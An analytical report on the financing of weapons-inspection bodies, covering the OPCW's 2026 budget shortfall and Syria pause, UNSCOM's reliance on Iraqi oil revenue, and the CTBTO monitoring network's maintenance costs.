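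Some states can't afford the cost. Other governments helped Russia pay to destroy its weapons, and the OPCW's continuing work in Syria depends mainly on voluntary contributions. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it would need substantially more money to establish the full extent of the country's chemical weapons programme. Members put €438,498 left over from 2023 into a special fund for the mission.

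## The OPCW's cash shortage of 2026

The OPCW now depends almost entirely on members' dues. By November 2026 members still owed about €20 million of that year's dues, a quarter of the budget, and the OPCW had spent its reserve. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, ordered a pause in operational work from 1 December. The pause affects Syria, where inspectors have been supervising the destruction of newly found chemical weapons.

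### A frozen budget

For about ten years, members held the OPCW's budget to zero nominal growth. In 2021 Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told members that the OPCW could no longer maintain its programmes under that rule, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Members responded by adding a limited adjustment for inflation to the 2022–2023 budget, which passed by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. The vote is an imperfect measure of support for more money because it covered both the budget and the work programme, although some members had wanted separate votes.

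The budget was €68.5 million in 2003 and €82.9 million in 2026, a rise of 21 percent in 23 years. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, matching the 2003 budget's purchasing power would take

68.5 × 1.02²³ = €108.0 million

so the 2026 budget buys about 23 percent less. But the OPCW also has less to inspect. Weapons-related inspections alone took more than twice as many inspector-days in 2002 as all inspections did in 2024, so some of the reduction was reasonable.

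In November 2025 members adopted another zero-nominal-growth budget, for 2026 and 2027. The United States supported it. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), it objected only to a passage urging the Director-General to consider gender balance. It dissociated itself from that passage, a way to object without blocking consensus, and said it would not support any future budget with similar wording.

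Members already knew that the OPCW was using its reserve to get through the year, and their budget decision asked the staff and governments to rely on it less. They also had €3.4 million left over from 2023, mostly late dues. They put just over half of it into cybersecurity and protecting the headquarters, which demonstrators had violently entered in 2021. Adding all €3.4 million to the reserve would have paid for only about two more weeks of work.

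The plan for 2027 also relied on late payments. Dues were to rise by about €0.9 million, and members expected to cover the increase with money left over from 2024.

### How the cash ran out

In July 2026 the OPCW's financial advisory body called the organisation's position "precarious" and warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August. Greg Koblentz, a chemical weapons expert at George Mason University, and 18 other specialists cited this warning in a September letter asking the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to pay the American dues. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces the letter.

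In October Dallafior said that the OPCW had received less than 65 percent of the year's dues, according to the Russian news report *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (Life.ru, 2026). Members owed €80.0 million for 2026, so at least €28 million was unpaid. By 23 November the unpaid amount had fallen to about €20 million, but the OPCW was worse off because it had used up its €8 million reserve.

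A rough calculation shows why the shortage became serious in November. It assumes that the OPCW started the year with a full reserve and no other cash, and spent its operating budget of €80.7 million evenly. By late November it had received about €60 million in dues:

available cash: 60 + 8 = €68 million

monthly spending: 80.7 / 12 = €6.7 million

68 / 6.7 = 10.1 months

On these assumptions, the money lasts until early November. Dallafior told staff on 20 November that the problem had become "particularly acute" in recent weeks, so the estimate is probably close.

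### How much of the gap is American?

The United States owes €17,603,687 for 2026, or 22 percent of all dues, according to OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). Koblentz told Reuters that it had paid only 20 percent of this by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it paid nothing more before 23 November, it still owed

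17.6 × 0.80 = €14.1 million

which is about 70 percent of the €20 million gap. This is more than Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom together owe in a year.

Other members therefore owed about €5.9 million, or 9 percent of their combined dues. Some of this shortfall was predictable, because some states were already in arrears a year earlier. China owed at most the full €5.9 million, so it must have paid at least 63 percent of its €16.2 million in dues.

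The 20 percent figure comes from one outside expert, and the September letter he had signed described the American dues as simply unpaid. The United States may have made a first payment of about €3.5 million after that letter. Dallafior's email to staff is consistent with a partial payment, since it said the OPCW's largest payer had not made its "full" contribution. The exact figure matters little here, because if the United States had paid nothing, its dues would account for 88 percent of the gap and other members would still owe about €2.4 million.

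The $90 million or $91 million mentioned in reports about the shortage is the OPCW's whole annual budget, not the American share. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) gives the budget as €83 million, or $91 million. At that exchange rate, the American share is about $19 million. The experts' letter gives it as $17 million, probably because the experts wrote a dollar sign in front of an amount in euros.

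### What the OPCW is pausing

Dallafior told the annual conference of members on 23 November that she had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, according to TASS (2026). Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027. The earlier date is more reliable because TASS and Life.ru both took it from her speech.

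Her email to staff said that deployments to Syria and capacity-building (training and other help for member states) would stop. She did not say whether routine inspections of the chemical industry would stop too. Sada El-Balad describes a wider risk that the OPCW can't pay for travel, security and equipment. That could also disrupt its investigations in Ukraine and leave it unable to respond to a new emergency, such as one in Sudan.

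A pause of one month saves little money. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, or about 17.5 a month, and cancelling one saves at most about €31,000. Cancelling a month of them would save

17.5 × 31,000 = about €540,000

or less than 3 percent of the missing €20 million. The OPCW would also save on travel to Syria and on training courses, but it must still pay its staff. If they take three-quarters of its spending, as they did in 2002, they cost about €5 million a month.

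At its normal rate of spending, the OPCW would end the year €12.7 million short even after using its reserve. The pause can cover only a small part of that. The OPCW could also delay paying bills, or spend 2027 dues that members pay early, as it did in 2000. Either would leave it with less money for 2027, which may be why Dallafior combined the pause with a review of next year's plans.

The shortage is also larger than the one in 2001, when the OPCW had almost the whole year to make savings. In 2026 the pause came with only a month left, although the financial advisers had given their warning in July.

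### Newly found weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria had declared. President Bashar al-Assad's government still kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began working with the OPCW to find what he had hidden.

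In May 2026 the OPCW's experts confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons from the Assad years. Syria began destroying them in August under OPCW supervision and had destroyed just over half by late September, according to the experts' letter. Syrian teams and OPCW inspectors were still searching for more. Dallafior visited Damascus in mid-October, about five weeks before she announced the pause.

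If inspectors stay away, Syria can either wait for them or destroy the remaining weapons without them. Waiting leaves the weapons in storage for longer, in a country where the state is still rebuilding its control. Destroying them without inspectors will make it harder for the OPCW to confirm what they were and how many there were, which matters because Assad's government had declared only part of its weapons.

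A pause of a few weeks would probably do limited harm. A longer one could stop the search for undeclared weapons while the Syrian government is willing to cooperate, and it may not always be.

### Why the November gifts could not fill the gap

Several European governments gave or pledged money for the OPCW's work in Syria during the shortage. In September, Ali (2026) reported that the United Kingdom had provided €585,000 (*UK provides €585,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). Denmark contributed more than €800,000 on 3 November (Alsaidi, 2026, *Denmark contributes over €800,000 to OPCW missions in Syria*). Later that month, Alsaidi (2026) reported that Spain had allocated €300,000 (*Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*), and Hadawe (2026) reported that Germany had pledged €1.4 million (*Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*).

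| Donor | Date announced | Gift (€) | Dues for 2026 (€) | Gift compared with dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 September | 585,000 | 3,226,032 | 18 percent |
| Denmark | 3 November | more than 800,000 | 429,221 | more than 186 percent |
| Spain | 16 November | 300,000 | 1,531,779 | 20 percent |
| Germany | 20 November | 1,400,000 | 4,600,996 | 30 percent |

The three November gifts come to about €2.5 million, an eighth of the missing dues. Even if they had come without conditions, they would have paid for only about 11 days of the OPCW's work. Sada El-Balad puts Spain's gift at €350,000, which hardly changes the total.

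But the donors set conditions. Denmark paid into a trust fund for the Syria missions, and Sada El-Balad reports that the November gifts were for specific funds and could not cover the general shortfall. The OPCW therefore can't use this money to pay an inspector at a chemical plant in another country or the heating bill in The Hague.

The OPCW is pausing deployments to Syria just after receiving money for them. It announced Germany's gift on 20 November, and Dallafior's email about the pause went out late the same day. She described the deployments as only "partly" funded by voluntary contributions. The rest has to come from the regular budget, which also pays for many of the staff and services that a mission needs. A donor can pay for flights and equipment, but the mission may still not go ahead if the OPCW can't cover its share.

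Members had foreseen some of this risk. When they adopted the budget in November 2025, they decided to fund most of the work in Syria from voluntary contributions for as long as that was sustainable, and to consider in 2026 whether the regular budget should contribute more. By the time they met again, the regular budget was short of cash.

Governments could have given money without conditions but had reasons not to. A donor can show its parliament what a gift for Syria achieved, whereas a general gift would in effect pay another member's dues. The United States would also have less reason to pay its share if others routinely covered it.

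### The American position

The United States has not publicly explained why it hasn't paid in full. On 24 November a State Department spokesperson declined to comment on specific payments to the OPCW, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). The spokesperson said the United States attached great importance to the OPCW's mission and to the efficient use of its budget, and would continue to support both.

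Erath thinks a general American scepticism about international organisations has delayed US dues to the OPCW, as well as to the UN. This is plausible, since the OPCW itself has long had support from both US parties. The dispute over gender balance is another possible reason, but American diplomats threatened only to oppose future budgets, not to withhold dues for this one.

Late payments make the OPCW less efficient. Dallafior said in October that staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their main work. During the pause, the OPCW still has to pay inspectors who can't carry out all their planned missions, so each completed inspection costs more.

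Even if the United States paid the remaining €14.1 million at once, the OPCW would need about €8 million of it to refill the reserve, and the other €6.1 million would cover less than a month of spending. Early in 2027, the United States will owe about €17.6 million more in dues for that year.

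## UN inspections in Iraq paid for with Iraqi money

The OPCW can't force a member to pay what it owes. The UN Security Council had more power over Iraq after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, and it ordered Iraq to pay for the inspectors who would disarm the country. Iraq refused for more than five years, and other governments kept the inspections going by giving cash and lending staff and aircraft. From December 1996 the UN took the money from Iraq's oil sales, which eventually brought in far more than the inspectors spent.

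### Iraq refuses to pay

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy these weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. In June the Council unanimously made Iraq "liable for the full costs" of the work (United Nations, 1991).

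Sanctions prohibited Iraq from exporting oil. The Security Council offered to allow limited sales and deduct the cost of the inspections from the proceeds, but Iraq refused. Members' compulsory UN dues didn't pay for UNSCOM either, so it had no regular income. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1994) explains that the Council had expected finding and destroying the weapons to take little time, and had improvised the funding.

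In October 1992 the Council tried to get the money without Iraq's consent. Governments that had Iraqi state oil in their countries had to buy it or arrange its sale, then transfer the proceeds to a UN account, according to the legal database vLex. Besides the inspections, the account was also meant to pay for war compensation, the return of Kuwaiti property and humanitarian aid (United Nations, 1992).

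The Council still depended on other governments to hand over the money. According to United Nations (1996), some governments that had confiscated the proceeds of Iraqi oil in 1991 had not transferred any of the money by December 1996.

### Where the early cash came from

By December 1993 UNSCOM had raised about $56 million. The amounts below are rounded and come from that month's report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

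| Source | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, through the UN account for Iraqi assets | 30.0 |
| Other money from the same account | 16.6 |
| Direct gifts from the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Kingdom | 4.9 |
| Loans from Japan and the United States | 4.5 |
| Total | 56.1 |

The UN later described the account for frozen Iraqi assets as UNSCOM's main source of cash in these years, but nearly two-thirds of what UNSCOM had received from it by 1993 was a Saudi contribution. Iraqi assets therefore provided at most $16.6 million, or 30 percent of UNSCOM's cash. Deseret News' *U.N. Panel with Important Task of Watching Iraq Is Nearly Broke* (1993) reports that Saudi Arabia had quietly agreed to help until Iraq could be made to pay. Saudi Arabia was grateful to the coalition for protecting it in 1991, and Iraq's missiles threatened it directly.

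UNSCOM nearly ran out of money twice. In June 1993 the IAEA and UNSCOM agreed to a $24.6 million contract for removing used nuclear fuel from Iraq. The UN guaranteed payment, so the contract had first claim on any new money, according to that month's *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1993). By 21 December UNSCOM had about $1 million left, enough until mid-January, and it needed $35 million for 1994.

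The second shortage was more serious. In October 1996, UNSCOM reported that it had received no new cash for more than six months (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1996). It expected to run out of money by the end of the year and to start shutting down its work in Iraq in January 1997.

### Lent staff and aircraft

UNSCOM managed with so little cash because governments lent it most of its staff. Its June 1993 report gives the numbers for each office.

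| Office | Staff | Paid by UNSCOM | Lent by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Bahrain | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Baghdad | 83 | 14 | 69 |
| Total | 140 | 43 | 97 |

In Baghdad, UNSCOM paid mainly for administration and logistics. Governments lent almost all the specialists, including 30 helicopter crew and 23 people who were destroying chemical weapons. By then, 33 countries had provided staff, equipment or services, among them Russia, China and Iran.

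UNSCOM valued this help at about twice its own cash spending. It had spent close to $120 million by October 1996, so the help was worth roughly $240 million and the work cost about $360 million in total. If the same ratio applied to the money raised by the end of 1993, the total by then was about $168 million, of which Iraqi assets covered at most a tenth.

Some of the help was given in the expectation of repayment. Germany estimated that its contribution, mostly aircraft and crews, would be worth close to $30 million by the end of 1993, and it wanted $17.5 million of that back. Most of the other governments that replied to UNSCOM's enquiry said their help was a gift.

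Relying on loaned staff and helicopters made the inspections vulnerable in other ways. Governments lent people for only three to 12 months, so UNSCOM constantly had to replace experienced staff. In December 1995 it faced losing some of its helicopters. The United Nations (1995) warned that the aerial inspection team would then be unable to make all the flights that monitoring required.

Relying on staff lent by governments also raised questions about UNSCOM's neutrality, as it does at the IAEA. In March 1994 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, accused UNSCOM of acting under the direct influence of one UN member. Iraq had its own reasons to discredit the inspectors and might have said this anyway, but the accusation was easier to believe because governments employed more than two-thirds of UNSCOM's staff.

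### A share of the oil sales

In April 1995 the Security Council offered Iraq what became known as the oil-for-food programme. Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil, and the UN would hold the proceeds and spend most of them on food and medicine for Iraqis. Iraq accepted in November 1996. The programme took effect on 10 December (United Nations, 1997), about three weeks before UNSCOM expected to run out of cash.

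The inspectors' share was 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue, as UN News' *At Iraq's request, Security Council transfers funds to nuclear watchdog agency* confirms. MEES's *Iraq Will Receive $1.3Bn In Food And Medicines After Deductions* (1996) puts the first limit on sales at $2 billion every six months. If the same share applied from the start, it yielded up to

$2 billion × 2 × 0.008 = $32 million a year

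At first, the share provided close to what the inspectors needed, since the United Nations gives UNSCOM's operating costs as about $25 million to $30 million a year.

Later income was much higher. Its yearly average can be estimated from the balance of the inspectors' account, which was $345.9 million at the end of 2004 (United Nations, 2005), and the length of the programme, which ran for about 6.4 years until the Council lifted most sanctions in May 2003. A low estimate assumes that the inspectors spent nothing from the account, and a high estimate assumes that they spent $30 million a year for eight years. Both ignore interest.

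low: 345.9 / 6.4 = $54 million a year

high: (345.9 + 8 × 30) / 6.4 = $92 million a year

Even the low estimate implies oil sales of almost $7 billion a year, compared with the original limit of $4 billion. The inspectors received a fixed share of the revenue, so their income rose with Iraq's exports whether or not they had more to inspect.

### Did the oil money lead to more inspections?

UNSCOM spent an average of about $22 million a year from April 1991 to October 1996. If that included the full cost of the contract to remove nuclear fuel, everything else cost about $17 million a year. The UN puts operating costs at $25 million to $30 million a year but doesn't specify the years. If that range describes the period after 1996, it would be an increase of roughly half or more over the $17 million.

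UNSCOM numbered its inspection missions, so we can estimate how often it sent them. It had reached number 65 in November 1993 and number 162 in September 1996, and it had sent more than 250 by the end of 1998.

| Period | Missions | Missions per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 1991 to November 1993 | 65 | 26 |
| November 1993 to September 1996 | 97 | 34 |
| September 1996 to December 1998 | at least 88 | at least 39 |

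These rates are approximate because the numbers don't strictly follow the dates. They also leave out most of the routine visits by monitoring teams based in Baghdad. The missile team alone made more than 150 such visits in the six months to October 1996.

The number of missions had already risen by about a third before the oil money arrived. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, and UNSCOM called the following months the most intense inspection period in its history, although it had almost no cash when they began. Its New York staff had also tripled between 1991 and 1996. Iraq's cooperation and the lent staff therefore probably affected the number of inspections more than the oil money did.

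The oil money made UNSCOM's work more secure. In 1993 UNSCOM complained that uncertain funding made it hard to plan. In 1995 it was trying to arrange the sale of nuclear material removed from Iraq, but the Russian side wanted large advance payments that UNSCOM and the IAEA could not afford. By October 1996 UNSCOM also needed to replace its vehicles. Without the oil money, it would probably have had to start closing a few months later.

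Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. During those four years the UN continued to set aside 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue for inspections, although inspectors had no access to the country. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over its assets and debts. The vote was 11 to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999).

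### The unspent balance

UNMOVIC's inspectors left again just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. Iraq's new government wanted the money back. It said it had no interest in weapons of mass destruction and asked the Council to close UNMOVIC, according to The Washington Times (2005).

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of $200 Million from Escrow Account* records that the Council agreed in June 2005 to release $220.3 million. Of this, $200 million went to Iraq's development fund and $20.3 million paid dues that Iraq owed to the UN. Leopold (2005) reports that Iraq had lobbied for months for all the money left in the oil-for-food accounts.

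The inspectors' account held $121.1 million on 30 June 2005, according to United Nations (2005). The change in the balance gives a rough figure for what UNMOVIC cost when it had no inspections to carry out:

345.9 − 220.3 − 121.1 = $4.5 million in six months

At $9 million a year, the remaining money would have lasted about 13 years. The Washington Times reported that the money could last another decade. The newspaper put the cost of UNMOVIC's 47 professional staff at about $1 million a year, but this is hard to believe because it comes to about $21,000 a person.

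The Council later used the account to pay Iraq's arrears of about $2.2 million plus €226,000 at the IAEA. In February 2007, Iraq asked for another €1.9 million to settle its arrears at the UN's industrial development agency, according to United Nations (2007). The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007.

By the end of 2004, the inspectors had left 59 percent of their money unspent if the high estimate of income is right, and all of it if the low estimate is right. This was a poor use of the money, since most of Iraq's oil revenue was supposed to buy food and medicine. The Council could have avoided the surplus by capping the account and returning any excess each year.

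### Why a treaty member would not agree to this

The oil share solved the funding problem that the IAEA and the OPCW have had in 2026. The inspectors' income didn't depend on a yearly budget vote, and no large contributor could delay it by paying late. The UN collected the money before Iraq's government had access to it.

Iraq could still influence the inspectors' income, because a share of oil sales brought in money only if Iraq chose to export oil. UNSCOM had asked in 1994 for long-term funding "free of Iraqi control". Iraq had blocked the Council's first plan for five years by refusing to sell oil. It accepted the later plan when it could expect about $1.3 billion in food and medicine from every $2 billion of oil.

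Even this limited success required unusual conditions. Iraq had lost a war, and sanctions left it no other legal way to sell oil. Its main export was easy to measure, and the UN controlled the account that received the proceeds. The Council could not impose such an arrangement on the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom, because each of them can veto its decisions.

A state deciding freely whether to join a treaty can refuse terms like these or stay out. If it accepted them, it would have to give an outside body first claim on part of its national revenue, which its parliament normally controls. It would also lose the power to hold down the inspectors' budget, a power the IAEA's largest contributors have used for forty years. The United States and Russia accepted a much milder rule when they agreed to reimburse the OPCW for checking their chemical weapons, and they still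 argued over small sums and paid late.

Treaty members also expect to be treated as equals. Iraq paid for its inspections as a penalty for its conduct, and no other country had to accept the same inspections in return. A government that agreed to a similar arrangement in peacetime would have to explain to its public why it had accepted terms imposed on a defeated country.

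## Building and running the nuclear-test-ban monitoring network

The CTBTO monitors from a distance, using sensors that record day and night, whereas the inspectors in Iraq usually had to visit a site to learn much about it. The CTBTO therefore spends much of its money on equipment that has to keep working for decades. Its members have paid for the network since 1997, although the test-ban treaty is still not in force.

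### What the network cost to build

The CTBTO certifies a station once it meets the organisation's technical standards. The table shows its progress by the end of 2025 and the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 88 percent |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84 percent |
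| Hydroacoustic (sound in the oceans) | 11 | 11 | 85 percent |
| Infrasound (very low sound in the air) | 60 | 54 | 98 percent |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles) | 80 | 73 | 96 percent |
| All | 321 | 293 | |

Of the 28 uncertified stations, eight are built, two are under construction and five are in contract talks. Work on the other 13 has not started. Forty of the radionuclide stations are also meant to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from an underground explosion. By the end of 2025, 32 had the equipment, and 26 of these systems were certified. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories could analyse particles to the required standard, but only five could do the same for gases.

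Members had provided the equivalent of $3,146 million by 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). About 80 percent went to verification, including $558 million for a capital fund that installs and upgrades stations. The rest of the verification money therefore came to

(3,146 × 0.80) − 558 = $1,959 million

The organisation has spent about three and a half times as much on running its verification system as on building and upgrading stations.

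Dividing the capital fund by the 301 stations installed by mid-2025 gives about $1.9 million each. The average is only a rough guide to the price of a new station, because the fund also pays for upgrades, and an undersea station costs far more than a seismometer on land. *Navigating the CTBTO* (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024) explains that some governments also contributed stations they already had. Using them made the network cheaper and quicker to start but left it with old equipment.

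### Where the yearly money goes

The CTBTO spent $158.0 million in 2025, compared with a budget of $139.3 million. Spending is the better measure of its work because it includes money that members had set aside earlier for equipment. The staff estimates below assume that each employee costs the same as at the IAEA, about €127,000 a year. Both bodies are in Vienna, but their mix of jobs differs, so the estimates are approximate.

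| Use of the money in 2025 | Amount (million, €1 = $1) |
|---|---|
| Staff who process and analyse data | about 13 |
| Staff who look after stations | about 10 |
| Staff who prepare on-site inspections | about 4 |
| All other staff | about 14 |
| Capital fund, for installing and replacing equipment | 23.5 |
| Other multi-year funds | 11.9 |
| Station contracts, data links, software, exercises and other costs | about 81 |

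By this estimate, staff account for about a quarter of the CTBTO's spending, compared with 74 percent of the IAEA's operational budget. The CTBTO spends most of its money on equipment and services, many of them at the stations.

### Who owns a station and who pays for it

Under the treaty, the state responsible for a station owns and operates it. This is usually the state where the station stands, but Australia and the United States also have stations in Antarctica. The secretariat in Vienna supervises the network and makes sure it works as a whole.

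The common budget pays for most of the work at certified primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations. The CTBTO contracts station operators, often national scientific institutes, to run and maintain the equipment. By mid-2025 it had such contracts for 170 certified stations and gas-detection systems. It had also introduced standard operation and maintenance plans at 141 stations, partly to keep operators' costs reasonable. Some governments pay for this work at their own stations as a voluntary contribution.

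For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, by contrast, the host state pays for operation, maintenance and security, and the CTBTO pays only to authenticate the data and send it to Vienna. This leaves the upkeep of more than a third of the network out of the common budget, but many developing countries struggle to pay for it. Two stations in Indonesia began sending data again in 2025 after Italy and the European Union paid for repairs, according to CTBTO (2025). That year the CTBTO obtained new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

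Auxiliary stations delivered only slightly less data in 2024 than primary seismic stations, so leaving the cost to host countries has not caused a general breakdown. Many hosts already run earthquake networks with their own maintenance staff. Problems arise in countries without such a network, where a missing station leaves a gap that a good station elsewhere may not fill.

The secretariat also tries to get tax and customs exemptions for its equipment. By the end of 2025, only 50 of the 89 host states had signed agreements that provide for these exemptions, and 42 of the agreements were in force. The CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, and customs delays can keep a station out of action even when the replacement part is paid for.

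### Why replacement becomes a permanent cost

A sensor network might be expected to cost most at the start and much less once it is complete. The CTBTO's capital fund has received an average of

558 / 29 = $19 million a year

since 1997. In 2025, when 94 percent of the stations were already standing, the fund spent $23.5 million. Inflation accounts for at least part of the difference, but capital spending has clearly not faded away. The stations that the CTBTO built first now need replacing while it is still building the last ones.

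In 2025 the secretariat certified one new station and worked on 62 replacement or renovation projects, finishing 13 of them. At that pace, renewing each of the 293 certified stations once would take more than 22 years. One year is weak evidence of a long-term rate, and some projects replace only part of a station. Still, the secretariat's upkeep strategy covers a similar period, from 2026 to 2048, with revisions expected every six years.

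CTBTO has saved money by keeping reliable equipment beyond its planned life. It gives priority to replacing parts that fail often or whose failure would shut a station for a long time. This works for a while, but CTBTO now says it can't keep relying on worn-out equipment. In 2025 it made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or at risk of it.

Repairs can be expensive in remote places. The undersea station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, has a damaged cable that the CTBTO planned to repair in 2026. The organization first had to test the cable from the shore, order a new section and find a suitable ship. Engineers are developing a modular design that would let a crew disconnect and repair one underwater part without disturbing the rest.

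Governments disagree about how much of this upkeep they should pay for now. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some argue that the network is running only provisionally, to show that it works, and doesn't need full maintenance until the treaty takes effect. Others reply that neglect would make the network much more expensive to restore later, and that it already provides valuable data. The second argument is more convincing because nobody knows when the treaty will take effect. After 30 years, a network on minimal maintenance would have to be largely rebuilt, and it would miss tests in the meantime.

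The dispute has sharpened since members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, having normally let it rise with prices. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025) describes "widely disparate views on the budget level" before members agreed. To soften the freeze, they let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 that they could have taken back, including $9.9 million for maintaining the stations. That helps for two years, but the stations will still be ageing when the money is gone. EU (2026) warns of growing "technical debt", meaning postponed work that the CTBTO will have to pay for later. Monitoring equipment in data centres would also have recurring maintenance costs.

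### Paying for a treaty that is not in force

Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The negotiators wanted the monitoring system to be ready when the treaty took effect, so in November 1996 the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission to build it. Signatories owe dues to the Commission whether or not they have ratified, so six of the nine states help to pay for the network, including the world's two largest economies. Tonga became the 188th signatory in July 2026.

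This arrangement has survived serious political setbacks. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but the last of its 32 monitoring sites was certified that December, and Russia still sends data to Vienna. The United States hosts stations and has donated software for analysing seismic data. Both countries can use the network's data without accepting the treaty's full obligations, which helps explain why they still support the network. Other governments value its civil uses, and by the end of 2025, 22 had signed agreements to receive data for tsunami warnings.

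The CTBTO can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, so its inspection work is less useful to members for now. The staff develop methods, test equipment and train people who may never carry out an inspection. Many members still want the budget to balance inspections with monitoring and data analysis.

The United States has treated the two kinds of work differently. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratification, stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring network. The Obama administration, which wanted to ratify the treaty, later rejoined the inspection work. The sum at stake was small compared with American dues as a whole. At today's staffing, a 22 percent share of the pay of the inspection staff would be

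4.2 × 0.22 = $0.9 million a year

or about 3 percent of what the United States owes. Refusing to pay for one activity can still do damage out of proportion to the money, because it turns compulsory dues into something like an earmarked gift. If other members did the same with the programmes they disliked, the secretariat could not rely on the budget they had approved.

The European Union and its members have been among the largest donors to inspection technology, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). In November 2026 the CTBTO was holding its first full-scale inspection exercise since 2014. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in Namibia (Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*).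 One team played the inspectors and another the state under inspection.

### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

For years the CTBTO collected more than 90 percent of its dues on time. At the end of 2025 members still owed 15.7 percent of the dollar part and 16.5 percent of the euro part, or about

(81.5 × 0.157) + (57.8 × 0.165) = 22.3 million

in dollars and euros combined. The capital fund spent only slightly more than this in the whole year. The number of staff rose from 312 to 325 at the same time, which added to the bills that the organisation can't postpone.

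The United States must have paid at least a quarter of its 2025 dues. Its share is about 22 percent of all members' dues, and only about 16 percent of the total was unpaid at the end of the year. It probably paid more, because 83 of the 187 members had not paid in full and other countries therefore owed part of the unpaid amount.

The CTBTO's voting rule is stricter than the IAEA's. A member loses its vote if it has not paid in full within a year of receiving the bill, unless the commission accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. Any of the 83 members that still owed money for 2025 a year after their bill arrived lost their vote in 2026, unless exempted. Many states are in arrears despite the rule, some for many years. The penalty is mild in practice because the commission and its working groups try to decide by consensus and seldom vote.

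Payments had improved slightly by May 2026, but not enough to end the shortage. In June, the EU (2026) called for action on the "current financial situation" and asked the secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans. In July, the secretariat presented another update of the 2027 budget, which the EU supported. In late August, the EU was still urging members to pay their arrears.

A funding shortage probably hurts the CTBTO more slowly than the IAEA or the OPCW. About a quarter of the CTBTO's spending goes to staff, so it can postpone more of its costs, such as replacing old sensors that still work. The stations keep sending data, and members may not notice any harm until several stations fail. By then, the repairs are likely to cost more than the replacements would have.

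### The cost of one more observation

The CTBTO's 2026 budget comes to about $463,000 for each installed station. The stations record continuously, so they cost no more to run in a year with a suspicious event than in a quiet one. An extra event mainly takes up analysts' time, which software is reducing. In 2025 a working group of members' technical experts approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the first list of events for analysts to check. At the OPCW, by contrast, an additional visit to a chemical plant costs up to about €31,000.

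The network also keeps its records, so governments can check an accusation years later. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The stations had recorded a seismic event there on the day of the alleged test, so experts could examine the data even though no one had planned for such a review. The data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

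The sensors can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, half the size the designers had aimed for and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd expects them to become more sensitive but says they will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, which the treaty also bans. For such small events, the cheap additional observation may be inconclusive, and the CTBTO would have to send inspectors to the site. It would have to pay for a large team, transport and equipment each time, much as other inspectorates do.

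## What inspections cost under the INF, START and Open Skies treaties

When the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988, each government paid its own inspectors and covered most of the cost of hosting the other side's. Each decided how much to spend, and there was no common budget.

Four treaties used versions of this model. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START limited long-range nuclear weapons from December 1994, and New START succeeded it in 2011. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft.

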